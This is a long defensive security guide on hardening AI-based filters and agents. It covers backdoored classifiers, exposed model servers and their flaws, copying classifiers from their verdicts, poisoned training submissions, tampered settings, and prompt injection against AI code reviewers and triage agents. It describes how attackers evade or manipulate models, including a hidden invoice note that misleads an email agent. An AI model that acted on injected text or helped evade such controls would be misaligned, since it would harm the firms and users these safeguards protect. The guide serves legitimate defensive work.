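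No sample size solves the problem of triggers. If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary messages, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The chance is zero if the attacker chooses a trigger that has never appeared in anyone's mail. The 0.1% limit doesn't apply to messages with the trigger, because none of the test messages resemble them. A backdoored classifier could match the vendor on all 6,000 messages and still deliver every message the attacker sends.

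Comparing results with the vendor's reveals only changes made after the vendor recorded its verdicts. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the vendor's copy has the same backdoor and the two sets of results will match, so the firm also needs a second set of messages that people have labelled. It should keep this set private because it contains employees' mail and because a tampered server could recognise published test messages and return the expected answers.

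The firm can compare each new version's verdicts on the private set with those of the previous version. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* recommends such comparisons and warns that most tests measure accuracy and never check for triggers. Some verdicts will change for legitimate reasons. If 30 of 6,000 change, an engineer can read all 30 messages in an afternoon. She should look for common features, such as an unusual phrase or links to the same domain. If the new version passes six different frauds that the previous one caught, and all six mention the same obscure company, the firm should keep the old version until the vendor explains why.

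The firm could reject a release if any file differs from the signed version, or if any score differs from the vendor's by more than rounding can explain. The same model and software should give the same answers, so the statistical limit of 0.1% does not make a few changed verdicts acceptable. The firm could also hold back a release that misses noticeably more of the labelled malicious messages than the previous version did, or whose changed verdicts follow a pattern that the vendor can't explain. It would keep both sets to rerun while the tool is in operation.

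A release that passes may still contain a backdoor, so the firm shouldn't rely on a single model. The invoice classifier is useful as a second check because a different publisher trained it. Suppose an attacker has a trigger that always gets past the main classifier, but the invoice classifier catches 60% of the attacker's messages. If the firm blocks whatever either model flags, 40% of those messages reach employees instead of all of them. The benefit disappears if both publishers trained on the same poisoned data, so the firm should ask each of them where its samples come from.

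## Closing the model server and its API

Once the example firm has accepted a model, it loads the model into an inference server. Anyone who can control that server can bypass the earlier checks, for instance by loading a different model under the same name. An outsider can also learn a lot about the filter by sending it messages and reading the replies.

### Three interfaces

The verdict API takes a message and returns a score or a decision. A stranger should not be able to change anything through it, but can still use it to study the filter or run up the firm's computing bill.

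The management API loads, replaces and deletes models, and creates the keys that other programs use. On an AI gateway, it also controls where requests go and which filters run. A stranger who can use it has roughly the same power as an administrator.

The submission endpoint accepts messages or files that users think the tool misjudged, and the vendor later trains on them. An outsider who can write to this endpoint can't alter the installed model but may influence the next one.

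Administrators sometimes open the management API by accident when they mean to open only the verdict API. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, offers both on the same port. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that a new installation accepts connections only from its own computer, but that the API has no login. If someone makes the port public, anyone can list, use, load, copy or create models.

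Suppose the firm runs a guardrail model on Ollama under the name "guard", and its gateway requests the model by that name. A stranger who can reach the port could put a different model under that name, and the gateway would accept its verdicts. The firm's weekly hash check could take up to seven days to find the change.

### Counts of exposed servers

Researchers usually count exposed servers by scanning the internet for each program's default ports and reading the identifying information each server returns. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* describes this method and uses data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Seven months later, insecurestack repeated Cisco's Shodan query in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on 293 days of repeated scans with Censys, an internet-scanning company. Help Net Security's *The internet’s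 attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) summarises a broader count by Censys. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN, and Cornelißen reports one by the security company Rapid7.

| Reported by | Date | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | Ollama servers seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
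| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers listed by Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| Help Net Security | July 2026 | Internet addresses running any of 44 AI products | 267,915 |
| Paganini | September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers in one scan by Rapid7 | 7,675 |

The three Ollama figures were produced with different methods, so they do not show a decline. SentinelLABS counted every server that appeared during the 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 servers were persistently online, which is probably the better estimate of how many an attacker could find on a given day.

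Growth is also hard to measure. The April figure is about 22 times the 1,139 Ollama servers that Cisco's Shodan query found in September 2025, but insecurestack attributes part of the rise to improvements in Shodan. Censys's total for 44 products rose 63% between October 2025 and July 2026, but more than two-fifths of that total is n8n, a program for automating office tasks.

There seems to be no equally good count for vLLM, a widely used inference server, or for LiteLLM. According to Cisco, vLLM's default port is 8000, which llama.cpp and LangChain also use, so finding port 8000 open is weak evidence of which program is running. LiteLLM uses a less common port, but Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* notes that LiteLLM's gateway accepts connections from every network by default. Installing it on a public server therefore exposes it unless a firewall blocks the port.

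These counts don't show how many of the servers run security tools. Many probably belong to hobbyists, since more than half of the Ollama servers in SentinelLABS's data were on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes. But a company's forgotten test server looks the same in a scan. Few servers have even basic protection. Mysterium VPN, which sells a product for hiding such servers, found a login prompt on only 2% of the endpoints it counted.

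Rapid7 found signs of outside access in the model lists of 4,209 of the 7,675 Ollama servers it examined (54.8%). On 1,817 of them, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. Models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus appeared on 1,190 servers, possibly including some of those 1,817. The real models can't be downloaded, so the listed ones were presumably small models that someone had renamed. The name in a server's model list is therefore poor evidence of which model the server is running.

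Most of the known attackers wanted computing power or passwords. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes a criminal service that scans for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tests the quality of their answers and sells access at a discount. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* reports that attackers used a decoy server's model-creation function to try to install software that mines cryptocurrency and accepts remote commands. An attacker who installs such software on a server running a guardrail model could also change the model's verdicts.

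### Server flaws that could change a verdict

Ollama has no login by design, and the firm can deal with that through settings. Bugs are harder to deal with, because even if the firm has closed the management API, a bug in the verdict API can give a stranger the same powers.

In August 2025 the security company Wiz published a chain of three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, that let an outsider take it over without a login. An error message revealed the name of a private memory area that Triton used to communicate with one of its components. Triton also lets clients share memory with it to speed up large requests, but it didn't check whether the area a client named was private. An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name, read and alter the server's internal data, and eventually run code. Wiz warned that an attacker could then steal models, read customers' data or manipulate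 the models' answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

The attack chain depended on a memory-sharing function that most mail filter customers never need. A proxy that passed on only verdict requests and replaced detailed error messages with a generic one would probably have stopped it.

vLLM had a flaw in 2025 that resembles the problem with pickle files. If a customer turned on an add-on called Mooncake, which moves data between several machines, vLLM accepted pickle data over an unprotected network connection. Anyone who could reach that connection could run code on the server. Later that year the security company Oligo found similar code in several other inference servers, whose developers had copied it from one another. A firm that switches from one server to another to avoid a bug may therefore get the same bug again.

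CVE-2026-42271 was a flaw in the management side of the LiteLLM gateway, where two functions ran commands on the server without checking whether the caller had an administrator's role. *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (Tom's Hardware) describes a campaign that probably used this flaw against LiteLLM, though the 3,400 victims also include servers that ran other programs. A fix had been available since April 2026, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June. In August, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) described attackers who collected passwords and keys from exposed LiteLLM gateways.

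| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Could it replace a model or alter its answers? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319, -23320 and -23334 | Run code without a login | Yes | 25.07 |
| vLLM with Mooncake, CVE-2025-32444 | Run code without a login | Yes | 0.8.5 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Run commands without an administrator's role | Yes, and switch off the gateway's filters | 1.83.7 |
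| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Read parts of the server's memory | Not directly, but the memory may contain keys | 0.17.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | Use up the server's memory without a login | No, but the server may stop giving verdicts | 0.25.0 |

Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, links the last flaw to one model family, Nemotron-VL, so a firm that doesn't use it may be less exposed. For other firms, the harm depends on whether the filter fails open.

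Updating quickly fixes known flaws but conflicts with the advice to wait a day before installing a release. *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new flaws in LiteLLM on 14 October 2026 and passed on the advice to update immediately. The malicious version 1.107.0 came out a week later, and a firm that had responded by always installing the latest version would have received it. If strangers can't reach the server, the firm can usually wait the day safely.

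### What a score gives away

Suppose an outsider can see that the firm's classifier gave a message a score of 0.97. They remove one phrase, send the message again and see 0.93. They now know that the phrase matters and roughly how much. They would have learned nothing from the change if they had seen only "blocked" each time, because both scores are above the threshold of 0.90.

A very simple filter shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it adds up a weight for each of $n$ words, so that the score is

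$$f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the message and 0 otherwise. Every exact score is then one equation with $n + 1$ unknowns, and $n + 1$ suitable messages are enough to work out the whole filter. For 5,000 words that is 5,001 messages. A plain verdict shows only which side of the threshold a message is on, so an outsider needs many more of them and still gets only an approximation. Real classifiers are far more complicated than this, but scores speed up copying them for the same reason.

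Will Pearce and Nick Landers demonstrated this in 2019 on a commercial mail filter, Proofpoint's Email Protection, without altering it. The filter wrote its scores into message headers (the technical lines that mail programs normally hide), which gave outsiders more information than they needed. They collected the scores, trained their own copy of the classifier and used it to find out which features of a message improved its score. According to the public vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634, which covers versions up to 8 September 2019, attackers could use such insights to get malicious mail delivered.

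Newer evidence shows that hiding the scores helps but does not solve the problem. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 real antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and the open-source ClamAV, using only the answers "malicious" and "harmless". They submitted many altered versions of about 120,000 malicious files to find which small parts of each file determined the verdict. Then they trained a separate copy of each product on the results.

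The copies gave the same verdict as the real products 97.4% of the time on average, when tested on files that were not used to build them. They also located 85% of the bytes that determined a verdict. ClamAV's detection rules are public, so the researchers could check whether they had found the real rules or a coincidence. In 97% of the cases they could check, the bytes they had found overlapped with the actual rule.

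The copies were accurate enough to help an attacker. The researchers used them to alter malware so that the products missed 84% of it on average, and to make nine of the 11 products flag harmless programs. The copies also stayed accurate despite regular updates. For the seven products followed over seven months, average agreement fell only from 97.5% to 95.9%.

The study covered only the scan of a file before it runs. The products might still have caught the altered malware by its behaviour or through a cloud service, so 84% overstates what a criminal could expect. The researchers also left out files larger than 1 MB and the 7% of samples whose verdict depended on 20 or more points in the file. Those samples may be harder to copy.

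Simpler copies, trained on the same products without information about which bytes mattered, still reached about 94.5% agreement. A vendor that returns only verdicts therefore makes an attacker work harder but can't keep the product's behaviour secret.

### Poisoning through submissions

MITRE ATLAS includes a case from 2020 in which McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. A tool for rewriting programs had produced the samples from one original, and they were near-copies with the same creation time. Some could not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family.

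A vendor that trained on all of these files would have counted one old program as many new ones and trained its model to classify some broken files as ransomware. The case shows that someone could add a large number of misleading samples to a source that many vendors share. It doesn't show that any product got worse, and the uploader's purpose is unknown.

A vendor's own submission endpoint can be riskier than VirusTotal, because the person who submits a message usually also supplies the label. An attacker can mark a fraudulent message as "wrongly blocked". If the vendor trains on such reports without review, the attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model or the training system.

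Suppose the example firm's vendor receives 20,000 corrections a day from all its customers, 200 of them from the firm. If someone steals the firm's submission key and sends 20,000 false corrections, the attacker supplies about half of that day's total. If the vendor accepts at most 400 a day from any customer, the attacker's share falls to about 2%. Severi and colleagues' attacks worked with similar shares of poisoned data, so 2% may still be enough to plant a backdoor, and the vendor needs other defenses besides the cap.

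### Safeguards in order

The firm should first make sure that nobody can reach the management API from the internet. If only programs on the same computer need the server, the firm can make it accept connections from that computer alone. If other machines need it, they should connect through a private network or a proxy that requires a login and passes on only verdict requests. Cornelißen warns that the sample proxy configuration in Ollama's documentation forwards requests without adding a login.

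Docker, the most common program for running containers, routes traffic to a container's published ports past ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. Even if the administrator has done everything else right, the firewall's settings may show a port as blocked when it is open. The firm should therefore test from outside, for example over a mobile phone's connection. A failed connection to one address doesn't prove that the server is closed off, because it may also be reachable through IPv6, a different port or a forgotten tunnel. Restricting outgoing connections to the few sites the server needs also helps, because a stranger who gets in then can't load a model from their own address.

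After that, the firm should give each program and person a separate identity. NSA recommends distinguishing users from administrators and requiring administrators to log in with more than one factor, from computers reserved for administration. The mail system's key should only allow it to request verdicts. An engineer can test this by trying every management function with that key and checking that the server refuses each request. This test would have exposed the LiteLLM flaw, in which two functions never checked the caller's role. Using a single master key for everything is convenient but risky. One such key, left in a public file, gave the attacker a way into the agent platform behind LiteLLM's October compromise.

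NSA also advises that an API return only the data its caller needs. The firm's mail system only needs to know whether to deliver or quarantine a message, so the server can keep the score in an internal record. The firm should remove the filter's headers before any message leaves its network, including automatic replies that return the original message. Engineers still need scores for the acceptance test and can get them through a separate identity that works only from the internal network.

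An attacker can learn even the bare verdict by sending a message. If the firm's mail server refuses the message while the sender is still connected, the sender gets an answer within seconds. Accepting the message and quietly quarantining it reveals less. But the firm wrongly blocks 999 harmless messages a day, and their senders would no longer find out that their messages weren't delivered. The firm might reasonably decide that slowing an attacker isn't worth that.

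Query limits come next, and they are weaker than they look. If an attacker needs $N$ queries, and the service allows $r$ queries a day to each of the attacker's $k$ accounts, the attack takes

$$T = \frac{N}{r \times k} \text{ days.}$$

An attacker who needs 10,000 queries under a limit of 100 a day per account would take 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. Halving the limit to 50 would delay the attacker with 100 accounts by a single day and would inconvenience every honest customer. Making accounts hard to get is more useful. If each one requires a contract and a check of the company's identity, getting 100 of them is expensive and leaves evidence.

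Query limits matter more for attacks that need many more queries. Yang and colleagues used an average of 67 queries for each malicious file, or about 8 million for the whole collection. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, an attacker with 100 accounts would need more than two years. But the researchers ran the products on their own computers, with no limit on queries. At an average of 1.9 seconds per file, the whole collection would take less than three days for one product. A vendor can't do much to limit queries while its product has to work offline.

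The vendor of an online service can also look for patterns across accounts. Rashid and Such (2023) point out in *MalProtect* that earlier monitors often examined each account separately, which an attacker can get around by using many accounts. Their own monitor pools the queries of all users and combines several signs of an attack, such as queries that share unusual features. They report that it reduced successful evasion by more than 80% for Windows and Android malware, though they ran the test themselves and used lists of features instead of working files. NSA also recommends watching for frequent or repetitive inputs, which the firm can do at a basic level with its own logs.

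Yang and colleagues suggest that products choose at random among several sets of detection rules, or give misleading answers to anyone who seems to be probing them. Either would make copying harder. But the firm's acceptance test relies on the same model giving the same answers, so randomness would make tampering much harder to notice. The vendor would at least have to let customers turn it off for a test.

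The vendor should quarantine submissions before anyone trains on them. It can group near-identical samples and count each group once, which would have reduced the VirusTotal uploads to close to a single sample. It can also require reports from several unrelated customers before accepting a correction, and have a person read some of the messages marked as wrongly blocked. Before releasing a model trained on the remaining submissions, the vendor should run a comparison like the one in the firm's acceptance test. These checks delay real corrections by perhaps a few days, so urgent mistakes need a quicker remedy, such as a temporary exception for one message.

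The last safeguard is to keep secrets out of the logs. NSA recommends recording a model's inputs and outputs, and the firm needs those records to detect misuse. But a complete log contains every secret that passes through the tool, so anyone who can read it may gain access to many other systems.

Intruders have already used stolen prompts to get into accounts. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the security company Dragos, as an experiment, sent about two million prompts containing unique links and passwords through AI hosting companies between July and November 2026. Intruders at some of these companies read the prompts and used the planted Amazon cloud keys for tens of thousands of requests. Some of the prompts were sent with a setting that was supposed to prevent the host from keeping them.

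The firm can have a program replace anything that looks like a key or a password-reset link before the server writes its log. The program recognises known formats, so it will miss a password written in an ordinary sentence. The firm should therefore also let few people read the log and delete full messages after perhaps 30 days, keeping scores and verdicts for longer. It can also use Dragos's method by placing a fake key in a test message once a month. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use that key, so any attempt means that someone has been reading the firm's mail or logs.

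## Setting permissions, thresholds and failure behaviour

Closing the management API keeps outsiders away from the example firm's settings, but administrators, scripts and malware running under an administrator's account can still change them. One bad setting can make a sound model useless, and checking the model file would not reveal it.

Suppose someone raises the mail classifier's threshold, so that it catches 700 malicious messages a day instead of 950. The number that reach employees rises from 50 to 300 a day, but no error appears. The filter may even seem to have improved, because a higher threshold also blocks fewer harmless messages. If wrongly blocked messages fall from 999 to 200 a day, employees complain less, and the share of blocked messages that are malicious rises from 49% to 78%.

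The firm reviews its settings once a month. If someone changes the threshold at a random time, the change lasts 15 days on average, and about 3,750 extra malicious messages arrive before the next review. NSA recommends monitoring an AI system's settings for unauthorised changes. A program that compared the threshold with the approved value every hour would limit the extra malicious messages to about 10.

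### Who can change what

The table shows one way to divide responsibility for seven settings that can disable a tool, for a firm with a security lead, a few central administrators and a help desk.

| Setting | What a bad value does | Who should be able to change it | What record should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Passes messages that the model scored as malicious | Security lead, with a second person's approval | Old and new values, the reason, and reference set results for both |
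| Exclusions (files or folders the tool doesn't scan) | Keeps malware away from the model | Central administrators, never the user of the computer | Exact path, owner, reason and expiry date |
| Allow-list | Delivers a sender's mail whatever its score | Mail administrators, at the help desk's request | Who asked, who approved, and expiry date |
| Monitor-only mode | Records detections but blocks nothing | Security lead | Machines affected, start date and planned end date |
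| Timeout | Delivers traffic unscreened, or holds it up | The server's engineer, with the security lead's approval | Old and new values, and the daily number of inputs without a verdict |
| Cloud look-ups | Leaves the tool with only its local checks | Central administrators | Machines without look-ups, and the reason |
| Uninstall protection | Lets malware remove the tool | Central administrators | Each removal, who authorised it, and the computer's last contact |

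Nobody should approve their own request. A firm with two administrators might then have to wait until Monday for an urgent change, so it also needs an emergency procedure. One administrator could make the change alone while the other receives an alert, and the old value would return after 24 hours unless the other administrator approved the new one.

To protect these records, NSA recommends backup storage in which nobody can alter the logs afterwards.

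A monitoring script can also produce a wrong record by reading a setting from the wrong place. Some firms check Defender's exclusions by reading the Windows registry, where Windows stores its settings. Microsoft notified customers that this would stop working on devices that use one of its management systems, and told them to use Microsoft's commands instead. An outdated script might find nothing in the registry and wrongly report that a computer has no exclusions.

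People usually add exclusions because scanning slows down a database or a build server. Excluding one data folder solves that problem, but so does excluding the whole drive, which takes less thought. A reviewer should therefore look for exclusions that are broader than their stated reason requires.

Allow-list entries can also be too broad. Anyone can type a supplier's address into the sender field, so the firm should exempt a message only if it also passes the standard checks that it came from the supplier's domain. The exemption can apply to the classifier's score while attachments are still scanned for malware. Entries need an expiry date because nobody complains about one that is no longer needed.

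Monitor-only mode is useful in the first weeks, when the firm wants to see what a new tool would block. At the example firm, two weeks in this mode would let through 13,300 messages that the classifier had correctly identified as malicious, so the old filter has to keep blocking until the new one takes over. The mode should end automatically on the planned date, because people forget that it is on, and the daily report can look much the same whether the tool is blocking or only recording detections.

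Changes that make a tool stricter need approval too. Palo Alto Networks warns that giving common, low-risk activity a high severity level can flood analysts with alerts and keep them from seeing the serious ones.

### Exemptions the customer cannot see

Some exemptions are built into the product. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published an attack on Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to judge whether programs were malicious. According to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), Cylance had taken the unusual step of designing its model to work as an allow-list too. The researchers could disguise known malware so that the model treated it as harmless. The attack evaded detection without altering the product, but it exploited an exemption that customers couldn't review like an ordinary setting.

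The researchers reported success with about 85% of the malicious files they tried, while Cylance measured 50% in its tests. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, considered the attack easy at either rate. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, objected to the description "universal bypass" because the technique affected only one of the product's anti-malware components. It added checks for manipulated files, changed the model so that a few properties could no longer dominate the score, and removed the properties that were easiest to manipulate. Installations that connected to Cylance's service on or after 21 July, three days after publication, should have received the fix automatically.

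BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to attack the new version with the same technique and some others. The product's machine learning detected every variation, but BlackBerry's announcement does not give the number of samples. CERT/CC expected attackers to find other properties to manipulate, and advised customers to have another layer of detection, such as a filter on the mail server.

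A similar weakness appeared more recently in Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product. Researchers at the security company InfoGuard found overly broad allow-lists in its behavioural rules, and the vendor removed them in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules*.

The example firm won't find exemptions like these by reviewing its own settings. It can ask each vendor which built-in exemptions override the model's score and whether customers can turn them off.

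### Local tamper protection

Because malware often gains administrator rights, many endpoint products have local tamper protection, which blocks changes to their files, processes and settings even from an administrator's account.

Microsoft (2026) described a campaign in which malware tried to change these settings. Counterfeit websites offered installers for popular programs, including Kaspersky's security software. The victims were mainly Chinese-speaking users and the Chinese operations of multinational companies. The installers ran malware that tried to add very broad exclusions to Microsoft Defender, in some cases for the entire C drive. If that succeeded, Defender's scans would skip malware anywhere on the drive, even though its models and signatures were intact.

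The malware made some of these changes through Windows' SYSTEM account, which has more power than an ordinary administrator account. It also disabled Windows Update. Defender raised alerts about changes to its exclusion list and automatically cut off some infected devices, but people still had to remove the malware. Microsoft doesn't say how many computers the exclusions took effect on.

Microsoft advises customers to turn on Tamper Protection, Defender's version of this safeguard, and says that it blocks such changes even from the SYSTEM account. To protect exclusions, however, the company must also meet two conditions in Microsoft's technical documentation. It must manage the device through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, and turn on a setting called Disable Local Admin Merge. Defender then ignores exclusions added on the computer itself. A firm that met only one of these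 conditions might believe its exclusions were safe when malware could still edit them.

The example firm can find out by testing a spare computer. An engineer with administrator rights tries to exclude an empty folder, once with a command and once by hand, and checks each time whether the attempt failed and whether an alert reached the security team. Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* explains that an administrator can still change protected settings in the Windows Security app, although other programs can't. An attacker who controlled the screen remotely could presumably change them in the app too if the computer had no central management.

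Central management has its own risk, because a policy set at the console can exempt chosen devices from Tamper Protection. The firm should require two people to approve each exemption and regularly check the list of exempt devices against the approvals.

Engineers sometimes need to change a protected setting. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* describes a troubleshooting mode that lifts the protection on one device for a limited time and then restores the protected settings. This is safer than turning the protection off and relying on someone to turn it on again. But restoring the settings doesn't remove malware that arrived while the protection was lifted, so the engineer should scan the device afterwards.

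A responder who finds a bad exclusion should remove the malware before deleting the exclusion. VPN Central's *Fake utility downloads install ScreenConnect and GPU miners on Windows PCs* describes another campaign whose malware could restore Defender exclusions after someone removed them.

Uninstall protection usually requires a password or token to remove the tool. If the whole company shares one password, it will eventually end up in the help desk's notes, and anyone who reads it there can remove the tool from every computer. Giving each computer its own token, replaced after use, limits the damage from a leak to one machine.

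Tamper protection can have weaknesses. In 2024 Shmuel Cohen of the security company SafeBreach presented a way around Cortex XDR's protection on Windows that involved its content files, which carry detection rules. Palo Alto Networks, the vendor, replied in *Proof of Concept (PoC) Bypasses Protection Modules in Cortex XDR Agent* (2024) that a practical attack requires administrator rights and that it knew of no malicious use. It released a content update, CU-1320, that detects and blocks the technique. Version 5.0 will not get a fix because it lacks the necessary module, so its users have to upgrade.

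The need for administrator rights is only partly reassuring, because tamper protection exists to stop attackers who already have them. A 2026 flaw that let attackers disable Cortex XDR on macOS also required local administrator rights, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-0230*.

Attackers can also load a faulty driver, a program that works closely with the Windows kernel, and use it to attack the security tool from there. The firm has to block the driver before the attack. Microsoft usually updates its main list of dangerous drivers only once or twice a year, but it offers a separate blocking rule with a list that it updates more often. The firm can first run this rule in a mode that only records what it would block.

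### When no verdict arrives

An attacker who can't change any settings may still benefit from how the tool is set to behave when it gives no answer. Suppose the example firm's classifier times out on a random 2% of messages because its server is too slow. If the tool fails open, it delivers those 20,000 messages a day unscreened, and 20 of them are malicious. The classifier would have missed one of those 20 anyway, so the timeouts let through 19 more malicious messages a day.

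More generally, let $M$ be the number of malicious messages, $d$ the share that the classifier catches when it screens them, and $q$ the share that it doesn't screen. A tool that fails open then delivers

$$M\,\bigl(1 - d(1 - q)\bigr)$$

malicious messages. With $M = 1{,}000$, $d = 0.95$ and $q = 0.02$, that is 69 a day instead of the usual 50.

The result is much worse if senders can cause the timeout, for instance with an attachment that takes too long to process. If half of the malicious messages did this, $q$ would rise to 0.51 and employees would receive about 535 malicious messages a day. Because malicious messages are a small part of all mail, the share of mail that timed out would rise only from 2% to about 2.05%, and the attack would barely show on a graph of timeouts. If all the malicious messages caused timeouts, all 1,000 would get through.

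Failing closed prevents this, but the firm would hold up 19,980 harmless messages a day to stop 20 malicious ones. A late reply to a customer can do more harm than a phishing message that an employee ignores. Failing closed also lets an attacker who can crash the classifier stop the firm's mail. Failing open is therefore reasonable when delays do serious harm and another safeguard remains, such as a tool that checks links when employees click them.

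The case for failing closed is stronger when an attacker needs to succeed only once and a user can easily try again. For example, a guardrail model might check requests to an AI agent that can make payments. If the guardrail gives no verdict, an employee whose request is blocked can repeat it a minute later, but the firm may never recover a fraudulent payment that is allowed through.

The example firm can do better than either extreme by trying each message up to three times and holding it for an administrator to examine if it still has no verdict. A message designed to cause a timeout would probably fail every time. If timeouts were random and independent, a harmless message would fail three times in a row with probability $0.02^3$, which comes to 8 messages a day. In practice the firm would hold more than 8, because timeouts cluster when the server is busy. Waiting a few minutes between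 attempts would reduce the number.

Retrying doesn't help when the whole server is down, so the firm needs a separate rule for outages. It could deliver plain-text messages and hold those with links or attachments until the server recovers. It should record any messages it delivers unscreened and screen them later, so that it can remove malicious ones from inboxes before more employees open them.

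Microsoft Defender Antivirus also takes a middle course, blocking a suspicious file for 10 seconds by default while it waits for a cloud verdict. Microsoft's *Configure the cloud block timeout period* explains that administrators can extend the wait before the file "is allowed to run". The check therefore fails open when the time runs out, although Defender's other protections still apply.

A slow connection could use up 10 seconds, and Microsoft's guide for evaluating Defender sets the extended check to 50. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check* (2026) lists the extension as a requirement in the US military's configuration guide for Defender. The extra time doesn't help a computer that can't reach the cloud. Employees may also have to wait longer to open an unusual but harmless program, though that seems a minor drawback for most offices.

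### AI agents and the text they read

The most important setting for an AI agent that triages alerts or reviews code is the list of actions it may take. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore use an email, log entry or code comment to include text that the agent treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection.

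An agent's permissions determine how much harm the same attack can do. Suppose the example firm's agent examines emails that employees report as suspicious, and the false invoice contains a hidden note saying that the sender is an approved supplier. If the agent can only label the report, the worst result is probably that an analyst ignores one malicious message. If it can edit the allow-list, it may let in everything else from the attacker's domain. If it has an administrator's key, it could change the threshold for the whole firm.

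A flaw in CodeRabbit, an AI service that reviews code, could have affected a very large number of customers because of the service's permissions. Amiet (2025) found the flaw while working for the security company Kudelski Security and describes it in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*. When a developer proposes a change to a program, CodeRabbit comments on it, warns of security problems, and runs ordinary code-checking tools on it. One of these tools, RuboCop, accepted settings from the code it was checking, and those settings could make it run part of that code. CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, but RuboCop was running outside it on a production server, so anyone with a free trial could run their own program there.

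The hostile text acted as instructions to RuboCop, so the attack didn't depend on deceiving the language model. CodeRabbit's review of Amiet's test code warned of a critical security risk while the server ran that same code. A filter that looked only for prompt injection would not have stopped the attack.

RuboCop could read the server's environment variables, which included a database password, keys to several AI providers' services and the private key that identified CodeRabbit to GitHub. With that private key, an attacker could have read and changed the code of CodeRabbit's customers on GitHub, including private code, and put malware into software that other people download. Amiet puts the number of repositories at 1 million, a figure from CodeRabbit's website, but says it probably includes repositories on other sites, such as GitLab, so the GitHub key alone probably gave access to fewer.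 He tested the key on only a few installations.

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the exposed keys within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no evidence that anyone else had gained access.

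Another AI code reviewer had similar problems. Amiet (2026) reports in *How We Exploited Qodo* that he obtained a key with administrator permissions to the company's Amazon cloud account, and that an attacker could also have gained write access to customers' code.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Read-only access to code is the simplest limit. CodeRabbit had permission to change its customers' code, but a reviewer that only comments needs only to read the code and post comments. Some features, such as applying a suggested correction, do require write access, so the vendor should let customers grant it separately. CodeRabbit did not have permission to edit the automated workflows that customers run on GitHub, so an attacker with its key would have needed another weakness to take control of them.

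Read-only access doesn't protect secrets, since a thief could still copy private code. The firm should also limit which repositories, mailboxes and logs an agent can read. Its email agent needs access to the reported messages and the sender's recent history, but not to the chief executive's inbox.

Isolated execution means running an agent's tools in the kind of sandbox the firm would use for a model file it can't convert. Amiet considers it practically impossible to prevent dozens of outside tools from ever running an attacker's code, because the tools keep changing. He recommends assuming that this will happen and running the tools in an isolated environment without environment variables. Tools that need the network should be able to reach only approved addresses. An analyst agent that opens attachments or runs scripts needs the same isolation.

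CodeRabbit had a sandbox, but one tool running outside it exposed the company's keys. CodeRabbit has since added an automatic check that prevents any service from going into production outside the sandbox. The example firm can ask its vendors whether they have such a check or rely on engineers to remember to use the sandbox.

Some actions should also wait for a person's approval, and NSA advises keeping a human in the loop where needed. If the firm's agent handled 200 reported emails a day and an analyst spent two minutes approving each result, the approvals would take almost seven hours and the agent would save little time. The firm could instead require approval only before the agent releases quarantined mail, edits a list or disconnects a computer, which might happen five times a day.

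The analyst should see the exact change and the original message as well as the agent's summary, because the attacker's text may have influenced the summary. The server that carries out the action has to enforce the approval, because a prompt injection could override an instruction telling the agent to ask first.

The other 195 results still need some checking. If an analyst rechecks ten of them at random each day, a general fault in the agent should soon become apparent. But the sample has only about a 5% chance of including any particular malicious email from that day, so the firm can't rely on it to catch a single successful injection.

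Short-lived credentials are keys or tokens that stop working after minutes or hours, which leaves a thief little time to use them. They help only if the thief can't obtain new ones. Amiet reports that CodeRabbit's access tokens for GitHub lasted at most ten minutes, but anyone with the private key stored on the same server could create more at any time. The vendor should keep such a key in a separate service, where the agent and its tools can't read it. For each review, that service can issue a token for one repository. Someone who stole the token would then have access to only that repository, for at most ten minutes.

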